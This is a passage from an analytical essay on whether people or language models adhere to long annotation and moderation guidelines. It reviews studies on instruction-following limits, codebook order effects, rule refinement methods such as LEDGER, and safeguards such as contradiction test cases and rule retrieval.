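Another reply to the adherence problem is to have a language model apply z, since a model, unlike a person, can reread all of it for every case. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave models the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. The model Gemma 4 handled about 61 posts a minute with only the 242-word list of labels and about 49 with the full 3,014-word policy. Twelve times as much text made it only a fifth slower, while a person would need over ten minutes to read the policy once.

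But this reply changes the scheme, which used people so that their understanding would govern new cases. When a model applies the text, its own default judgement fills the gaps, and the text might as well be written for the model. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how well models follow long instructions.

Writing tasks suggest that they often miss some. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models for short essays that met between 10 and 160 rules at once, mostly on words to include or avoid. Software checked every rule. The results for Claude Sonnet 5 were among the best:

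| Rules | Essays that met every rule | Success per rule, if failures were independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 94% | 99.4% |
| 20 | 75% | 98.6% |
| 40 | 24% | 96.5% |
| 80 | 0% | under about 95% |

Much of the drop in perfect essays comes from the number of rules, since a model that follows each of 80 rules 99% of the time would write a perfect essay only 45% of the time. But the last column also falls, so the model seems to have become less reliable on each rule as the list grew. The true fall is probably larger, because every list included the same five harder rules, such as an exact closing sentence, and these were a smaller share of the longer lists, making those lists easier on average.

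Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, found a similar pattern with shorter lists of harder rules, such as writing without a particular letter. Across 15 models, the success rate per rule was about 71% with one rule and 41% with eight. Models met all eight only 5.7% of the time. A few strong models must account for most of those successes, because if every model had met each rule independently 41% of the time, they would have met all eight in under 0.1% of attempts. The strongest, GPT-5.5, fell below 50% at seven rules. Planning before writing made no difference, and letting models correct themselves or retry delayed the drop by only one or two rules.

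Vasileva found that one failure did little to predict another, and concludes that errors simply accumulate. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, attribute some of the decline to tension between instructions. The two findings are compatible because Vasileva's software discarded combinations of rules that couldn't all be satisfied, whereas real guidelines haven't been filtered this way. *AGENTIF* (2025) tested instructions for AI agents that averaged 1,723 words and about 12 requirements, and reports that models rarely followed the longest ones perfectly. It recommends splitting up the task.

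These results overstate the problem for labelling, because an essay has to satisfy every rule on the list, while only a few of the rules in a guide to dogs apply to a photograph of a greyhound. Newer models will probably also be able to follow longer lists, since GPT-5.5 was far ahead of the others.

### Models with full annotation guidelines

In labelling tasks, more detailed instructions have mostly helped. Majumdar and colleagues counted 177 rules in Bluesky's policy. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved how often models flagged posts and raised their F1 by up to 25%. F1 combines missed violations and false alarms into one score, with 1 as perfect. With the full policy, the best model scored 0.60 on random posts, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own system. The 0.60 score rests on few cases, because the researchers judged only 27 of the 1,000 random posts unsafe. The model caught about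 18 of those and wrongly flagged about 15 others.

Majumdar and colleagues also asked models which parts of the policy supported their decisions on posts that Bluesky had moderated. Gemma 4 cited only half of the rules, and 40% were cited by neither it nor Qwen 3.5. This resembles the nursing-home inspectors who used a small part of their rulebook, but it doesn't prove that the models skipped rules, since many may not have applied to any of the 1,000 posts. A model can also choose a label first and then find a rule to justify it, as people do.

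*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested adherence more directly by having four models classify what one party had done to another in news reports, using 15 categories. The distinctions depend on rules. For example, announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, carrying it out as a protest, and ending it as yielding. Average F1 rose from 0.46 with category names alone to 0.57 with short definitions and 0.63 with examples and rulings on difficult cases.

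He and colleagues then reversed the order of the entries in the fullest codebook. This shouldn't affect any label, but it changed 21% of them. Accuracy barely moved, from 61.9% to 62.5%, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the problem. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less sensitive to order. People might be sensitive to order too, but the researchers didn't test them.

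Models also have default judgements that are hard to correct. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, asked nine models to find toxic messages in several datasets, each with its own definition of toxicity. Adding definitions, examples or automatically refined prompts corrected only 34.8% of the errors models made when given only the task's name. When the researchers supplied a definition from the wrong dataset, the models' labels changed but their stated confidence did not fall. A project therefore can't rely on a model's stated confidence to reveal that the instructions are wrong.

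Models' agreement with people varies by task. In *Assessment of Bias in Clinical Trials with LLMs Using ROBUST-RCT*, four models applied the simplified risk-of-bias tool to the same trials as human reviewers. Their agreement with the reviewers' consensus ranged from 0.46 to 0.69 on Gwet's AC2, another measure that corrects for chance agreement. These figures are rough because there were only 54 judgements per model.

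The closest thing to imitative generalisation with a model in place of people is LEDGER, a method from Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*. One model labels a few hundred examples using an official policy, and another writes extra rules to fix the mistakes. The labelling model cites a rule with each new decision. Software then counts how many errors each rule fixed and how many correct labels it broke:

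change in accuracy = (errors fixed − correct labels broken) / cases

Badhe and Tiwari found that rules written only from past mistakes often cause errors in other cases that contain the same keywords. A rule that fixes 12 errors in 400 cases but breaks nine correct labels raises accuracy by less than one percentage point. LEDGER therefore states when not to apply each rule and puts exceptions before prohibitions. Over several rounds, it keeps reliable rules, rewrites harmful ones and deletes unused ones. On three datasets, the rules raised F1 averaged across categories by 4.2 to 11.1 points over the official policy alone.

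Like imitative generalisation, LEDGER selects a text based on what a reader does with it. It doesn't test whether people find the rules plausible, so a rule like the one about white pixels could be kept if it worked on the examples.

Rules that suit a model don't necessarily help people. LEDGER's rules carried over to other models, but Tai and Li's own revisions had mixed results. A change based on one model's mistakes raised that model's F1 by 0.044 on statements that share credit, but lowered another model's by 0.029. Tai and Li recommend having people apply the old and new versions independently, but hadn't yet done so themselves.

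Models can also draft the whole policy. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction (2026)* reports that a model moderated content better with policies that another model had compiled from web research than with no policy. Policies written entirely by people still did best overall. Summarising the model-written policies sometimes made them less accurate, so detail that would burden a person can be worth keeping for a model.

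### How people rate AI systems now

Developers already ask people to judge AI systems by written rules, though people rather than models have usually written those rules. DeepMind broke good behaviour down into 23 rules for Sparrow, a chatbot it presented in 2022, and asked raters about each rule separately. In some sessions, raters tried to make the chatbot break a particular rule and then judged whether it had. Sparrow broke the rules in 8% of these attempts.

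Rating one rule at a time removes most of the burden on memory, and the rater can't cite the wrong rule. However, checking one conversation against all 23 rules takes 23 judgements. The much longer specifications that OpenAI and Anthropic now publish for their models' behaviour would take far more work to check this way, unless something first selected the relevant rules.

Recent agreement figures for people rating AI transcripts are modest. In *Conduct Under Pressure (2026)*, three people coded how language models behaved when a user pushed back. One had written the codebook and spent about 45 minutes going over it with the other two, who were students. Their alpha on 50 transcripts was 0.46 before any discussion. Six language models given the codebook agreed with each other more, with an alpha of 0.66.

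The models' higher agreement could come from shared habits, but results on a related task suggest that the codebook's text had an effect. On that task, the same six models matched the author's labels with a kappa of 0.84 to 0.91 using the codebook, compared with 0.68 to 0.81 using a simpler set of rules. Models and people still barely agreed on whether a model had held its position and explained why (0.21), though they agreed almost perfectly on whether it had held its position and warned the user (0.87).

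*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked (2026)* reports higher agreement in a study of an AI agent that helps people reflect. Two people agreed on 86% to 96% of items, depending on what they were labelling, but these percentages don't correct for chance. The researchers tested language models only on items where both people had agreed. This made the answer key more reliable but excluded the items where the codebook was probably least clear.

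### Safeguards

Projects using imitative generalisation could measure adherence directly by including cases where the text and default judgement give different labels. Ordinary cases give little information about adherence. Suppose people are right 97% of the time when they apply the text and 90% when they don't. Even if a project knows both figures exactly, 1,000 ordinary cases measure an adherence of 60% only to within about 21 percentage points. With 100 cases where default judgement is always wrong, the margin is about ten points.

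A project can use these test cases without knowing the true answers, as long as it knows what the text implies. It could show people a husky on grass or a greyhound in snow, even if the labelled photographs contained neither, and so check for lapses that the search can't detect because they matter only on new cases. But somebody has to work out what the text implies, and for a library-sized z that may be nearly as hard as the original task.

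Gated instruction used test questions of this kind with crowdworkers. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to model training. Their "contradictory example training" aims to make a small model interpret the policy it is given rather than memorise one. They report that the model is at least as accurate as much larger models across seven kinds of harmful content. They work for the company that makes the model, so an independent test with deliberately reversed policies would be useful.

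If annotators recorded the rule behind each label, as Ruggeri and colleagues had them do, a project could see which parts of z people use. LEDGER mainly adds a count of what each rule fixes and breaks. The same count would work for people if another group labelled the same cases without the rule. It would be especially useful for rare rules, because the project could notice that people were skipping a correct rule before the search deleted it.

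Showing people only the relevant rules is the most obvious remedy for length, but whatever selects the rules can leave out the one that matters. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation (2026)* compared the two approaches for a moderation model judging comments in large online communities:

| Rules the model received | Violations caught | Harmless comments left alone | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
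| All of the community's rules | 43.9% | 63.2% | 53.6% |
| Only rules that a search retrieved | 28.7% | 87.6% | 58.2% |

The average improved, but the model caught a third fewer violations. A system that never flagged anything would score 50% on this measure, so the average can rise just because the model flags less often. He et al. also found that retrieved entries gave a lower average F1 than the full codebook (0.59 against 0.63).

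People may benefit more than models from a shorter selection, since reading costs them more. The evidence so far is thin:

| Safeguard | Tests with people | Tests with language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases where the rule contradicts default judgement | Part of gated instruction; precision improved, perhaps because of the tutorial | Mismatched definitions in Casanova and colleagues, to diagnose the problem rather than fix it |
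| Recording the rule | Two annotators, with no clear gain in agreement on labels | Part of the method in Badhe and Tiwari, with higher F1 |
| Showing only relevant rules | No clear gain with ten rules or fewer; Facebook's specialists improved, but it gave no figures | Fewer violations caught, and a lower F1 in He and colleagues |

A project that uses the last safeguard should have someone check a sample of cases against the full text and count the relevant rules the selection missed. Otherwise people could label a case wrongly and still appear to adhere perfectly, because they applied everything they were shown.
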